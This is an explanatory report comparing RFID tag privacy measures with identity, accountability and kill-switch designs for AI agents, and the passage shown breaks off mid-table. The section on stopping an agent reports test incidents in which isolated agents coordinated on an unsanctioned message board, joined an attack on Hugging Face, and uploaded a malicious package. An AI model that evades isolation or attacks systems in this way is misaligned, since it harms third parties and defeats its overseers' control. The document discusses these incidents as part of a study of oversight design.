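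Every program would get the same number. Two websites whose software had read it could therefore compare records and find shared customers, even those who had used a different name at each site. Gladman warned that this could undermine pseudonyms, which in some countries let people speak about politics with less fear of persecution. He also accepted that pseudonyms carry risks for society, and wanted decisions about how to control the feature to weigh both concerns carefully.

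Privacy groups called for a boycott of Intel. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *New computer chip*, Intel responded by turning the feature off by default. Critics thought this inadequate, and CNNfn's *Pentium III battle persists* (1999) reports that by mid-February they were accusing Intel of misleading the public about the change. The off switch would also protect people only as long as websites were willing to serve customers who left the number off.

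### Wi-Fi and internet addresses

Every Wi-Fi device has a hardware address, called a MAC address, and for years phones broadcast theirs while looking for networks. Anyone with a receiver could recognise a phone that came back. Apple began replacing the real address with changing random ones in iOS 8, and Microsoft began doing so in Windows 10.

Early versions of MAC address randomisation worked badly. Martin, Mayberry and colleagues (2017), in *A Study of MAC Address Randomization in Mobile Devices*, defeated it on about 96% of Android phones by extending earlier techniques for recognising devices from the signals they send. They also found that devices commonly sent their real address when they should have used a random one, and that a flaw in Wi-Fi chips could be used to track every device that used randomisation, regardless of manufacturer.

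More recent attacks use device features that stay the same when the address changes. Puig and colleagues grouped Wi-Fi requests by phone with up to 89.6% accuracy, using hardware details and signal strength at three receivers. But they had only 22 phones, and they simulated the signal strengths for stationary phones within five metres of the centre. The accuracy figure is also calculated over requests rather than phones, and three phones sent about two-thirds of the requests. *Persistent Device Identity for Network Access Control* (2026) reports that such methods work less well in crowds and that a system update can change a phone's signature.

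*CrossLink* (Dutta, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) found a more basic problem, which doesn't depend on hardware details or faulty software. A phone sends separate temporary identifiers over Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and the mobile network, and these change at different times. Suppose a phone is using Bluetooth address A and mobile identifier X at noon. At 12:05, A changes to B while X stays the same. A few minutes later, X changes to Y while B stays the same. An eavesdropper can now link A to Y through X and B, although the phone never used A and Y at the same time.

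In simulations of a dense city, based on measurements of real phones, this method reconstructed full traces for 83% of users, compared with 22% for the best method that used only one type of signal. A full trace covers the whole period in which the eavesdropper's receivers could observe the phone. A small trial with real devices confirmed that the linking works. Dutta and colleagues did not try to name anyone, but they point out that this is fairly easy once a trace reaches someone's home or workplace.

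Internet addresses have a similar weakness. An address in IPv6, the newer addressing system, has two halves, one for the customer's network and one for the device. An older scheme derives the device's half from the device's hardware address, so that half stays the same wherever the device goes. *Follow the Scent* (2021) describes two defences. Devices pick random values for their half, and internet providers change the customer's half, often daily.

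A single device that keeps the same device half can undo both defences for a whole household. Suppose a home has a laptop that randomises its device half and a smart television that does not. When the provider gives the home a new network half overnight, the television appears under it with its usual device half, so any company that both machines contact can tell that the laptop is in the same home as yesterday. *One Bad Apple Can Spoil Your IPv6 Privacy* (Saidi, Gasser and Smaragdakis, 2022) examined a day of traffic in July 2021 at a large European provider and found that about 19% of 11.3 million customer networks were at risk in this way.

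The old scheme has also become slightly more common. *WikIPedia* (Rye and Levin, 2025) studied the addresses that Wikipedia and its sister sites record when people edit without logging in. Addresses of the old type made up less than 1% of weekly IPv6 addresses between 2017 and 2023, but nearly 3% in December 2024. More than half of the hardware addresses inside them matched no registered manufacturer, which suggests that some were random. A random hardware address hides the make of the device, but the device can still be tracked if it keeps one random address for each network, as Android and iOS devices do for most Wi-Fi networks.

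### Licence plates

Cars have carried visible numbers for over a century, and some researchers now use the licence plate as a model for agent IDs. For most of that time, a police officer had to be present to write down a plate, so few people's movements left a record. A camera that reads plates automatically can record every car that passes, with the time and place. Although the plate itself has not changed, someone can now type in its number and get a list of where the car has been.

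Shostack's post links the visitors' forms to this development. It quotes a man named Bucholz, who expected plate readers to become so cheap that companies would put them on every taxi and delivery truck. Police forces in the United States can now search shared networks of such cameras, so an officer in one town can look up a car's movements in another. Police can also look up the owner in an official register, but someone without access could often work out the owner from where the car is parked overnight.

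How much history builds up depends on what the cameras keep. A camera that compares each plate with a list of stolen cars and deletes the rest can find stolen cars without keeping a record of everyone else. If a camera stores every plate, people can later search the records for things nobody had thought to look for when the car drove past. A detective can use those records, and so can a stalker who has a friend in the police.

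### What an agent gives away

An agent that uses a new session number at every website could still be easy to follow if just one other thing about it stays the same, as with the television in the IPv6 example. This might be the cryptographic key it signs requests with, its network address, or a credential showing that it has permission to act.

Suppose the woman who booked the Chicago hotel also has her agent look for a clinic and a new job. If the agent signs all three sets of requests with a key unique to her, the three websites' records will match, and the hotel has her card details, which can identify her. To link the records, the websites would still have to share them, or another company, such as a payment service, would have to see traffic to all three.

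How closely a key can be used to follow a person depends on how many people share it. If an operator uses one key for a million customers, a website can learn from the signature which company runs the agent, but very little about the customer. If each customer has her own key, it singles her out everywhere. A key for each agent instance falls in between, because it links the requests within one task but doesn't link one task to the next unless something else stays the same.

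The content of an agent's requests can also identify the person using it, and may be more sensitive than the identifier. Flanagan's examples are people who use agents because a disability makes websites hard to navigate, who want a new contract without their current clients knowing, or who are working out whether they can afford to retire. An observer could learn their goals, the limits they face, and which decisions they are willing to hand over. No single website needs all of this information. Flanagan is particularly worried that different services could use the information agents exchange to establish trust to match up one person's activities. She argues from examples and has no measurements of how often this happens.

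Browsers and accounts already leak much of this information, and Flanagan concedes that tracking companies and data brokers have drawn conclusions from people's browsing for years. If the woman signs in to the hotel's website under her own name, the hotel learns nothing new about who she is from a permanent key. The key matters more when she visits websites without signing in. People can clear their cookies or use a different browser, and Flanagan notes how much effort has gone into limiting tracking from one site to another. A permanent key that every website required would undo much of that work.

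Agents might reveal less to websites than browsers do. An agent that runs on its operator's servers can show websites the operator's network address instead of the woman's, and it can compare room prices without mentioning her $600 limit. But the operator then sees the clinic, the job search and the budget together, under an account that probably already has her name on it.

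## Did the RFID kill switch work, and what is the equivalent for an agent?

The kill command could permanently disable an RFID tag, but shops seem to have used it rarely. Most tags on clothes were attached to a label that customers threw away. AI agents have no single equivalent, because "kill switch" can mean at least four things: stopping the program, revoking its credential, withdrawing the principal's permission, and deleting the records the agent leaves behind. Most agent kill switches protect other people from the agent, whereas the RFID kill command protected the person carrying the tag.

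### How the kill command works

Sources disagree about who proposed the kill command. In January 2003 RFID Journal reported that the Auto-ID Center had added a "kill switch" to its chip specifications after suggestions from privacy groups. That September its editor, Roberti, wrote that Wal-Mart had proposed it. Both accounts could be true, since the Center dealt with retailers as well as privacy groups, but neither gives a date for the proposal or cites a document. Roberti mentioned Wal-Mart's role while arguing that privacy protests had not caught the company off guard, so he had some reason to stress it.

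In the main standard for retail tags, which NIST describes in its RFID guidelines, killing a tag takes four steps:

1. The company that encodes the tag writes a 32-bit kill password into a reserved part of its memory and keeps a copy in a database.
2. At the checkout, a reader picks up the tag's number, and the shop's computer looks up the matching password.
3. The reader asks the tag for a random 16-bit number, uses it to disguise half of the password, and sends the result. It does the same for the other half with a new random number.
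4. The tag removes the disguise and compares the password with its own copy. If they match, it never answers a reader again.

The reader disguises the password with an operation called exclusive-or, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they are the same. If four bits of the password are 1011 and the tag's random bits are 0110, the reader sends 1101. The tag combines 1101 with 0110 to recover 1011. The reader's signal can carry a kilometre or more in ideal conditions, but an eavesdropper would also need the random bits, which the tag sends so faintly that a receiver usually has to be within four metres.

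Without a password, anyone with a reader could disable every tag in a shop. The previous generation of tags had 8-bit passwords, and an attacker could try all 256 in seconds. A 32-bit password has about 4.3 billion possible values, but an attacker may need far fewer guesses if the company doesn't pick it at random. NIST warns that a four-digit PIN stored as text also fills 32 bits but has only 10,000 possible values, and that tags typically let a reader keep guessing.

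A company can also leave the kill password unset. According to a technical guide from RFID4U, a new tag's password is zero, and a tag with that password ignores the kill command. This protects the stock from vandals, but the customer can't have the tag killed later.

The kill command was meant to protect customers, but the company held the password. NIST points out that ordinary consumers can't kill a tag themselves, because they have neither a reader nor the password, and can't easily tell whether a tag is dead. A killed tag also keeps its data in memory, where someone with the tag and specialised equipment might still recover it. Killing a tag doesn't change what the shop's computers have already recorded about it.

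### Three objections and a tag that tears

In *Disabling RFID Tags with Visible Confirmation* (2005), Karjoth and Moskowitz considered the kill command the most promising privacy measure available but found three weaknesses in it. Both worked at IBM and were proposing their own design.

They objected that the passwords were complex to manage. A razor may pass from a factory to a distributor to any of several thousand shops, and the shop that sells it needs the right password to disable its tag at the till. Giving many tags the same password makes this much easier, but then anyone who learns it can disable all of them.

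A dead tag is also useless to its owner. A shop can't use it to accept a return without a receipt, and a manufacturer can't use it to check whether an item is part of a recall. In *Don't kill the Internet of Things*, Hoepman compares the choice between killing a tag and leaving it live to a social network where you must accept either no friends or everyone. He expected many people to keep their tags live for a small discount, or because the shop needed a live tag to honour the warranty.

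Finally, customers can't see whether the command worked. The tag may not have received it, or may only be "asleep", and someone could wake it later. In 2003 the checkout company NCR built a prototype kiosk that tried to read the tag again after killing it and then reported "no tag found" (RFID Journal's *NCR Prototype Kiosk Kills RFID Tags* (2003)). But a kiosk with a faulty reader would presumably report the same thing. NCR's kiosk also killed tags one at a time, which the company's director of technology management called "not very effective".

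Metro's deactivator showed customers a tag's product code and let them press a button to turn it into zeros. This confirmation could mislead them, because the chip's serial number was not erased. FoeBuD's *German RFID Scandal* quotes Katherine Albrecht's complaint that customers were "misled into believing that the tags can be killed". SecureIDNews' *Future Store Keeps RFID Except in Loyalty Cards* (2004) reports Metro's reply that it never stored the serial number with product, purchase or customer data. That may well have been true, but customers had no way to check it, and other companies' readers could still recognise the chip.

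Karjoth and Moskowitz proposed a "clipped tag", which the customer disables by hand. One version has perforations across the antenna, like those between postage stamps. Others have an antenna that the customer scratches off with a coin or peels away with a layer of the label. The chip stays on the product but loses most or all of its antenna.

IBM later had a label manufacturer make samples from standard tags. Karjoth and Moskowitz reported that tearing the label cut the range from 10 metres to about 2 centimetres. A shop could still read the tag for a return if the customer held it against a reader, but a reader in a doorway could not. This answers all three objections, since the customer needs no password, can see the tear and can still use the tag. But it works only if the customer knows about the tag and can reach it, and a thief can tear a label as easily as a buyer can. The inventors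 acknowledged the risk of fraud, especially at self-checkouts.

### What shoppers preferred

Spiekermann (2007), in *Privacy Enhancing Technologies for RFID in Retail*, reports two experiments run in cooperation with Metro between 2004 and 2006. Both used a between-subjects design, in which each participant sees only one version of the material and the researcher compares the groups. The first had 234 participants from Berlin, chosen to resemble the German population. They watched a film about RFID shopping that ended in one of four ways:

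| What happens to the tags at the exit | Participants |
|---|---|
| The shop leaves them on | 54 |
| The shop kills them | 51 |
| The shop locks them, and the customer can unlock them with a password | 74 |
| They stay on, and a phone service screens readers by the customer's privacy settings | 55 |

People in the last two groups then placed themselves on a scale from 1 (kill the tags) to 11 (use the privacy technology). The average was 4.03 for the password and 3.31 for the phone service, but the difference was not statistically significant. The film had also shown uses for live tags at home, such as returns without a receipt and warnings from a medicine cabinet. Even participants who liked these services more than average leaned slightly towards killing the tags, averaging 5.61 for the password and 4.44 for the phone service, both below the scale's midpoint of 6.

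In *RFID and the Perception of Control*, Günther and Spiekermann (2005) report that 73.4% of 129 people preferred to have the tags killed, 18.0% were willing to trust the privacy technology, and 8.6% were undecided. These are almost certainly the same people as in the first experiment, because the article describes one group of 74 and another of 55 who saw the same two endings. The percentages therefore don't add another 129 people to the evidence.

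The second experiment, a year later, had 306 participants from four German regions. Of these, 98 saw the film in which the tags stayed on and 208 saw the one with the password. The average preference in the password group was 4.00, almost the same as before. Spiekermann also asked this group to explain their choice. Of the 175 people who did, 62% favoured killing the tags, 20% favoured the password and 18% were in the middle.

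Most of the 108 people who favoured killing the tags did not trust the password. Twenty-seven doubted its security, and 17 thought that readers would still recognise them somehow. Another 23 worried about the consequences for society. Neither participants' general concern about privacy nor their trust in the retailer predicted their choice, but the more helpless they felt despite the technology, the more they wanted the tags killed. Easier tools would probably not have changed many minds, since participants already expected both to be fairly easy to use.

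The experiments are decent evidence of what people wanted after a short introduction to the subject. Metro had no obvious interest in this result, and participants rated the second experiment's films as roughly neutral. But more than four in five had never heard of RFID before that day, and they gave up nothing by choosing to kill an imaginary tag. Spiekermann cautions that Germans may care more about privacy than others, and that a different lock, such as a fingerprint, might have done better than a password. She also cites an average correlation of about 0.53 between what people say they intend to do and what they do, which means stated intentions account for about 28% of the variation in behaviour. Hoepman's prediction that people would keep their tags for a small discount could therefore be right even if nearly everyone in Spiekermann's studies answered honestly.

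### How often shops killed tags

No retailer or regulator seems to have published a count of killed tags, but indirect evidence suggests that tags were rarely killed. In the early years there were few tags to kill because most were on cases and pallets, as Wal-Mart and the tag maker Alien Technology told the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC).

When Wal-Mart began tagging jeans and underwear in 2010, it did not kill the tags at checkout. RFID Journal's *Why Isn't Wal-Mart Killing the Tags?* (2010) roughly estimates that doing so would have cost $480 million, based on 4,000 stores, 40 checkouts per store and $3,000 per reader. By the article's guess, less than 1% of the goods sold had tags. Rather than kill the tags, Wal-Mart asked its suppliers to put them in labels and packaging that customers would discard.

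The article also points out that without readers at the tills, Wal-Mart could not link a particular pair of jeans to a buyer. To kill a tag at the checkout, however, a shop needs a reader there, where the customer often pays with a card that carries her name. The same equipment can record which tag she bought before killing it. If she tears off the label, a shop that uses tear-off labels and has no reader at the till may protect her better.

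*Measuring the Impact of RFID in Retailing*, a 2018 report by Adrian Beck of the University of Leicester, covers ten retailers and brands that together used nearly 1.9 billion tags a year. None of them mentioned keeping track of privacy concerns such as requests to kill tags, and their anecdotes suggested that such concerns were almost non-existent. Beck offers three possible explanations: the early fears were exaggerated, customers have stopped worrying, or customers don't know that the tags are there. The report's evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. Companies that don't count requests may still receive some, and the report was published by GS1 UK, part of the organisation that runs the tag standard.

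Some shops did kill tags. Bischof writes in *Consumer Interaction with RFID Fashion Labels*, a paper from the chip maker NXP, that a label's life often ends when a reader at the till kills it or when the customer tears it off and bins it. RFID Journal's *The Case for Washable RFID Tags* describes most tags on clothes and shoes as hangtags or stickers that people quickly remove. This suggests that throwing tags away protected shoppers' privacy more than the kill command did. However, a tag thrown away without being killed still works, and NIST warns that someone could read discarded tags to find out what a person or organisation buys.

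The industry's 2005 guidelines left tags working by default, and the European Commission's 2009 Recommendation mostly reversed that. EuroCommerce, a retail trade body, objected that having to obtain consent would burden shops and make them less competitive, according to a statement on bakenet.eu. Without counts of deactivated tags from before and after 2009, nobody can say whether the change led to more deactivations.

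The default determined who had to disable or remove the tags. If customers had to do it at a kiosk like NCR's, which took 15 seconds per item, a basket of 20 items would take five minutes, and few people would bother. If shops had to do it, they would have to pay for readers or find a cheaper method, such as removable labels, which suited retailers under either default.

### Stopping an agent

Suppose the woman in the Chicago example sees that her agent is about to pay $900 for the hotel, and she presses a button marked "stop". The button could do any of four things, and she might need more than one.

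**Stopping the process.** The operator can end the program, and so can anyone else who controls the computer it runs on. If the agent runs on her laptop, she can end it herself. The hotel can only refuse the agent's requests, so the agent can still try another hotel.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An agent that sends two requests a second could still send 70 more in that time. The 35 seconds also exclude the time it takes somebody to notice the problem and order the halt, which may be much longer.

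A halt stops only the copies the operator knows about and controls. If the agent has hired a price-comparison agent from another company, the hired agent keeps running. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Stopping one agent would have made little difference. The developer of a model that anyone can download has even less control, because it can't halt copies on other people's computers.

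Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. Anthropic (September 2026) disclosed that its model Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a test. Ending the model's run would have left the package there for others to download.

**Revoking the credential.** A credential is a signed statement that others can check, such as one confirming that the agent may book on the woman's behalf. The issuer, which might be the operator, her bank or an identity service, can cancel it. The agent keeps running, but services that check the credential should turn the agent away.

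How quickly revocation takes effect depends on how those services check credentials. If a hotel asks the issuer about each one, revocation works almost at once, but the issuer learns about every hotel, clinic and employer the agent visits. If the hotel checks only the signature and the expiry date, the issuer doesn't learn about the visit, but a cancelled credential keeps working until it expires. If an issuer cancels a one-hour credential after ten minutes, a thief can still use it for 50 minutes. A five-minute credential shortens that window, but the agent has to renew it twelve times an hour.

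Revocation does not stop sub-agents that hold their own credentials, and it may not end sessions that a website has already opened. It also fails if the woman gave the agent her own password. She then has to change it, and may have to sign in again on all her devices.

**Withdrawing permission.** Only the woman, or someone acting for her, can decide that the agent should no longer book hotels. She might still want it to manage her calendar, so withdrawing that permission doesn't necessarily mean stopping the process. Conversely, an operator might revoke a stolen credential even though she still wants the trip.

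When a user withdraws her agent's permission to book a hotel room, the withdrawal takes effect between her and the operator as soon as she tells the operator, but the hotel doesn't know. In American agency law, apparent authority lasts until the other party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has permission. If the agent books the room a minute after she changes her mind, she may still owe the hotel for it. Withdrawing permission therefore works properly only if the operator tells the services relying on it and any sub-agents.

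Permissions also accumulate as a user connects more accounts to an agent. According to Fortune (December 2026), OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. Someone who has connected an email account, a shop and a payment service may have to disconnect all three, possibly in different places. A list of every connection, with one button to cancel them all, would help, although it could not recall an email the agent had already sent.

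To delete the trail, each organisation that holds records has to delete its own. For the Chicago booking, that means at least the operator, the hotel and the payment service, as well as any company whose agent helped with the search. Deletion can take weeks. Under EU data protection law, a company normally has a month to respond to an erasure request, and it can refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim.

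A court can also prevent deletion. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others. The order to keep new logs lasted until September. Users who pressed "delete" in those months saw nothing on the screen to indicate that the logs still existed.

Deletion conflicts with the other three acts because people usually stop an agent when something has gone wrong, which is when they need its records. The woman needs the operator's logs to show that she set a $600 limit. An operator whose agent broke into a network would have a reason to prefer a stop button that also cleared the logs. So stopping an agent should preserve its records for a fixed period, and deletion should be a separate step.

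### Whom the switch protects

A shopper who killed an RFID tag protected herself from tracking by anyone with a reader, and nobody outside the shop lost much, so it made sense for the customer to control the switch. When an operator halts an agent that is attacking a network, the halt protects strangers, and the agent's principal may lose by it. The principal can't be the only one who controls an agent's kill switch, because a fraudster would never use it.

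Letting other people shut down an agent creates a risk that RFID tags hardly posed. A customer can still use a razor after its tag is killed, but a person whose agent stops halfway through a visa application or a house purchase could lose much more. Whoever can halt the agent therefore has power over that person. NIST's warning about shared kill passwords also applies to agents. If one order can stop every agent an operator runs, anyone who steals the ability to give that order can stop them all. An operator can reduce this risk by requiring two people to approve a mass shutdown, though this makes the shutdown somewhat slower.

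The privacy equivalent of the kill command is to retire the agent's identifier and leave the agent running, just as a razor still works after its tag is killed. After the Chicago booking, the agent could discard the key it used with the hotel and take a new one for the clinic, so the two websites could not match their records by key. But somebody would have to keep a record of whose key it was, which a shop doesn't need to do when it kills a tag. Otherwise, the hotel would have no one to pursue if the booking turned out to be fraudulent.

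Karjoth and Moskowitz's objection about visible confirmation is harder to answer for agents than it was for tags. A customer can see that a label is torn, but the woman who presses "stop" sees a message from the operator's app. That message may be accurate about the operator's servers while the price-comparison agent is still sending requests from another company's. To know that every agent had stopped, she would need a confirmation from each company whose agent joined the task, and the operator would need to have a list of those companies before she pressed the button.

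## Can an agent prove it is accountable without being trackable?

An agent can prove that it has permission, or that it has stayed within a limit, without giving websites an identifier they can use to track it. But nobody can trace its actions to a person afterwards unless someone can undo the anonymity. Designs differ mainly in who can do this and how much they can uncover.

Identity system vendors tend to assume that accountability requires identification. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) reports that leading vendors treat "no anonymous agents" as a baseline requirement and tie every agent to a verified person or organisation. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) notes that the traces auditors need also allow tracking from one service to the next. RFID researchers faced the same conflict, with much weaker hardware.

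### Hash locks

A hash function turns any input into a fixed-length output that nobody can feasibly turn back into the input. The hash lock used one to hide a tag's number from strangers:

1. The owner picks a secret key *k* and stores its hash, h(*k*), on the tag.
2. The locked tag answers every reader with h(*k*) and nothing else.
3. The owner's reader looks up h(*k*) in a database, finds *k* and sends it to the tag.
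4. The tag hashes *k*, compares the result with the stored value, and gives its real number if they match.

A stranger can't learn what the product is, but gets the same h(*k*) at every reading, so h(*k*) works as well as a serial number for tracking someone.

The randomised version fixes this by having the tag pick a new random number *R* each time and send *R* together with h(*k*, *R*), so two readings of one tag look unrelated. The owner's reader has to try every key it knows until one gives the right hash. Juels (2005) explains in *RFID Security and Privacy* that this work grows in proportion to the number of tags. With a billion tags and a computer that calculates ten million hashes a second, identifying one tag could take 100 seconds, which is far too slow for a shop or a warehouse.

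Researchers found ways to shorten the search, but Juels notes that each has a drawback. Molnar and Wagner arranged the keys in a tree and gave each tag one key per level. If the tree has three levels and each node has 1,000 branches, a reader can identify any of a billion tags after trying at most 3,000 keys. But tags on the same branch share keys, so an attacker who breaks open one tag learns some of the keys in others. In Dimitriou's scheme, a tag changes its answer only after a legitimate reader identifies it, which makes the search easy but leaves the tag trackable between those readings.

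### Blocker tags

Juels, Rivest and Szydlo instead left the product's tag almost unchanged. In their design, a shopper carries a separate blocker tag, which exploits the way some RFID readers distinguish between tags that respond at the same time.

Suppose tags have three-bit numbers, and tags 010 and 011 are in range. The reader requests the first bit, receives only 0, and skips every number that starts with 1. It requests the second bit and receives only 1. For the third it receives both 0 and 1, which shows that two tags are present. A blocker sends both 0 and 1 in response to every request, so all eight possible numbers seem to be present. With 96-bit numbers, the reader would have to work through 2^96 of them, and it stalls.

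The blocker protects only tag numbers that begin with 1, so that it doesn't disrupt the whole shop. The shop keeps that first bit at 0 until the sale and changes it to 1 at the checkout. A blocker in the shopping bag then hides the groceries on the way home. Once they are out of the bag, a "smart" fridge can read their tags, which would be impossible if the shop had used the kill command.

Radio is unreliable, however, and Juels conceded that even a well-placed blocker might fail and that readers might be able to filter out its signal. A vandal could also use a blocker to jam a shop's readers, although Garfinkel, Juels and Pappu reply that jamming was already possible without one. A milder version, the soft blocker, signals that readers should not scan private tags, and auditors check that they comply. RSA Laboratories, where Juels worked, demonstrated the soft blocker in a mock pharmacy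 in 2004.

### Why agents can do more than tags

A blocker costs about as much as an ordinary tag, but hash locks and other cryptography need circuits that cheap tags don't have. Juels estimates that a basic tag has at most a couple of thousand logic gates, of which a few hundred are available for security. A compact design for AES, a standard encryption method, needed about 3,500 gates. Better chips were unlikely to help, because a retailer choosing between a ten-cent tag with cryptography and a five-cent tag without it would buy the five-cent one.

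An agent runs on a computer that already performs cryptography every time it opens a secure website. It can store long secrets, generate good random numbers and prove mathematical statements about its credentials. Computing time still matters to websites that handle thousands of requests a second, but it no longer rules out the stronger methods.

### A different name for every website

A pairwise pseudonym is a stable identifier that differs for each party it is shown to. OpenID Foundation's *OpenID Connect Core 1.0*, a widely used standard for signing in to one service with an account from another, suggests this way of calculating it:

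pseudonym = SHA-256(site ‖ account ‖ salt)

SHA-256 is a common hash function, ‖ joins pieces of text, and the salt is a secret that the sign-in provider keeps. An airline gets the same value each time a customer returns, so it can remember her preferences or ban her. A job board gets a different value for her, and the two companies can't match the values without the salt.

The provider can match the two identifiers because it calculated both. Anyone who stole the salt and a list of account numbers could also match them. In *Core 8.1*, an entry on OpenID's issue tracker, Dzhuvinov says developers have copied the example formula literally. The entry instead proposes HMAC, a standard way of mixing a secret key into a hash.

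The standard also lets a group of websites under common administrative control receive the same pseudonym, so a company that owned both a pharmacy and a job board could arrange to recognise the same customer at both. Several proposals for agent IDs use pairwise pseudonyms, and how much privacy they provide will depend partly on which websites can share a pseudonym.

### Tokens that work once

Some websites only need to check that somebody has vouched for an agent and that it isn't sending too many requests, not which agent it is. Privacy Pass, an internet standard, lets them do this with blind signatures, in which the issuer signs a number without seeing it.

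In the version based on RSA, a common signature method, the issuer publishes two numbers, *n* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. Raising a number to the power *e*, raising the result to the power *d*, and taking the remainder after division by *n* gives back the original number.

1. The agent picks a random string *k*, hashes it to a number *m*, picks another random number *r*, and sends the issuer *m* × *r*^*e*.
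2. The issuer checks that the agent's user still has tokens left, then raises what it received to the power *d*. The result equals *m*^*d* × *r*.
3. The agent divides by *r*, which leaves *m*^*d*, a valid signature on *m*.
4. The agent sends *k* and the signature to the website, which checks the signature and makes sure that nobody has used *k* before.

With toy values of *n* = 33, *e* = 3, *d* = 7, *m* = 5 and *r* = 2, the issuer receives 7 and returns 28. The agent halves this to get the signature, 14. The website checks that 14³ leaves a remainder of 5, the value of *m*, when divided by 33. The issuer never saw 5 or 14. Any number it signed could have led to this token with a suitable *r*, so even with complete records it could not work out whose token this was.

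Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) considers this method for agents. If one customer of an AI platform attacks a website, the website's easiest defence is to block the platform's addresses, which also shuts out the platform's other customers. The platform could instead allow each user, say, 100 tokens an hour. Cloudflare sells protection against bots and would probably benefit from such a scheme, but it is right that blocking by address punishes people who did nothing wrong. Cloudflare supports signatures that identify the platform, but says that using them to identify individual users would be an unacceptable privacy risk.

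The company also finds three faults with simple tokens. Each token adds about half a kilobyte of traffic. The limit applies to all websites together, because spending the same token at two sites would let them match the agent's visits. The issuer can't revoke tokens it has handed out, so an attacker who has 100 tokens and is caught after 20 requests can still spend the other 80.

Two newer schemes deal with the first two faults. In Anonymous Rate-limited Credentials, the agent gets one credential with a secret *s* and a limit *N*. For its *i*-th request to a website it sends

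tag = F(*s*, site, *i*)

where F is a function whose outputs look random to anyone without *s*. It also proves that *i* lies between 1 and *N*, without revealing *i*. With a limit of 100, the first 100 tags look unrelated. For the 101st request the agent has to reuse a value of *i*, which produces a tag the website has already seen.

Anonymous Credit Tokens work more like a prepaid card. The credential contains a hidden balance, and the website deducts from it at each visit and issues a new credential for the remainder. An agent can't make several requests at once, because it has to wait for the new credential before making the next request. In both schemes the website and the issuer must share a private key, so a credential from Cloudflare would work only at websites that use Cloudflare. Versions that any website could check would take more computing power.

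### Proving a fact without showing the credential

An anonymous credential can also carry facts about its holder, such as "may book travel" or "valid until Friday". The holder shows some of these facts and hides the rest. David Chaum described the idea in 1985. It relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing why.

One of the simplest proves that an agent knows a secret *x* behind a public value *y* = *g*^*x*:

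1. The agent picks a random *v* and sends *t* = *g*^*v*.
2. The website replies with a random number *c*.
3. The agent sends *z* = *v* + *c* × *x*.
4. The website checks that *g*^*z* = *t* × *y*^*c*.

The equation holds if the agent knows *x*, and an agent that doesn't know it has almost no chance of correctly answering an unpredictable *c*. Since *v* is random and used only once, *z* reveals nothing about *x*. Credentials use the same pattern to prove a longer statement, roughly "I have the issuer's signature on a list that includes these facts". The agent disguises the signature differently each time, so two proofs don't match.

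In the Chicago booking, the hotel could have asked the agent to prove that the price was within its spending limit. The agent could have proved this for a $500 room without revealing that the limit was $600, but it could not have done so for the $900 room. The woman would have had no dispute to settle, and the hotel would have learned less about her than it did from her card.

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) combines such proofs with rate limits. An organisation called an attester first vets the agent's operator, for instance by checking that it is a registered company. The agent then proves to each website, once per period, that it has the attester's approval. The proof includes a value calculated from the website's name and the period, so the website can detect an agent that comes back for a second allowance in the same period. After this proof, the agent uses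 the more efficient rate-limited credential for each request. The proposal is an early draft, and Rescorla and Barnes warn that it has not yet had significant security analysis.

Rescorla and Barnes also acknowledge what websites would lose. A website could not ban one agent by name, audit what a particular agent did, or build a record of its behaviour. It could only complain to the attester or stop accepting everyone the attester approves. The two intend this, because they want to make it hard for websites to discriminate against individual bots.

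A website that wants to recognise returning agents could use a scheme by Kalos and Bernstein (2025), in *BBS per Verifier Linkability*. It adds a pairwise pseudonym to an anonymous credential:

pseudonym = H(site)^*s*

Here H turns the website's name into a suitable mathematical value, and *s* is a secret that the issuer helps to randomise but never learns. The agent proves that the *s* in the pseudonym is the one in its credential. The website can then recognise or ban the agent, but neither other websites nor the issuer can track it. With the OpenID method, the sign-in provider can still track the agent.

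Kalos and Bernstein also describe a way to allow oversight. In their fictitious example, a company buys hazardous chemicals under a different pseudonym at each supplier, so that the suppliers can't piece together its formulas. The company gives *s* to a safety monitor, which can add up the purchases and spot hoarding. But anyone with *s* can recognise the buyer at every supplier for as long as the credential lasts.

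### Signatures that an opener can trace

None of these methods lets a defrauded website find the person responsible unless someone has kept a record linking the identifier to that person. *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (Palakodety, 2025) sketches a system in which people generate many unlinkable identifiers and prove that each belongs to someone who is not on a block list. But the coordinator who maintains the list never sees the identifiers, so can't tell whom to block when a shop reports a bad one.

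Group signatures provide the missing link. The agent signs as an unnamed member of a group, such as all customers of one operator, and a designated opener can find out which member signed. In a common design, each signature has two parts:

C = Enc(opener's public key, member's ID)
π = a proof that C contains the ID of a genuine member, who signed this message

The website checks π, which shows only that a member signed. Encryption with fresh randomness makes C look different every time, so the website can't link two visits. The opener decrypts C with a private key.

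Juels and Pappu had proposed something similar for banknotes with RFID tags. Each tag would send an encrypted serial number that only a law enforcement agency could decrypt. To prevent tracking, shops and banks would regularly re-encrypt the number, because the tags could not do so themselves. Juels called the system very cumbersome, but an agent would not need this outside help because it can do its own encrypting.

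The opener's key is dangerous because it works on every signature, so it can reveal who asked a pharmacy about HIV medication as easily as who defrauded an airline. A group can reduce the risk by dividing the key among, say, five organisations and requiring three of them to cooperate. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* examines a related division of knowledge for China's national agent-identity layer. Whether public agencies should hold any part of such a key is both a political and a technical question.

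### One agent at three websites

Suppose the woman's agent asks a pharmacy about a prescription, searches a job board and looks up flights with an airline. With one global key, all three websites receive the same identifier, such as G71. With pairwise pseudonyms from a sign-in provider, the pharmacy receives P19, the job board J84 and the airline A02, and each site receives the same pseudonym again if the agent returns. With single-use tokens, each request carries a new random string.

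The table assumes that the websites have no other information. The investigator starts with one website's records and has the cooperation of the issuer or, in the last row, the opener.

| Method | One website | Two websites that share records | Issuer | Investigator |
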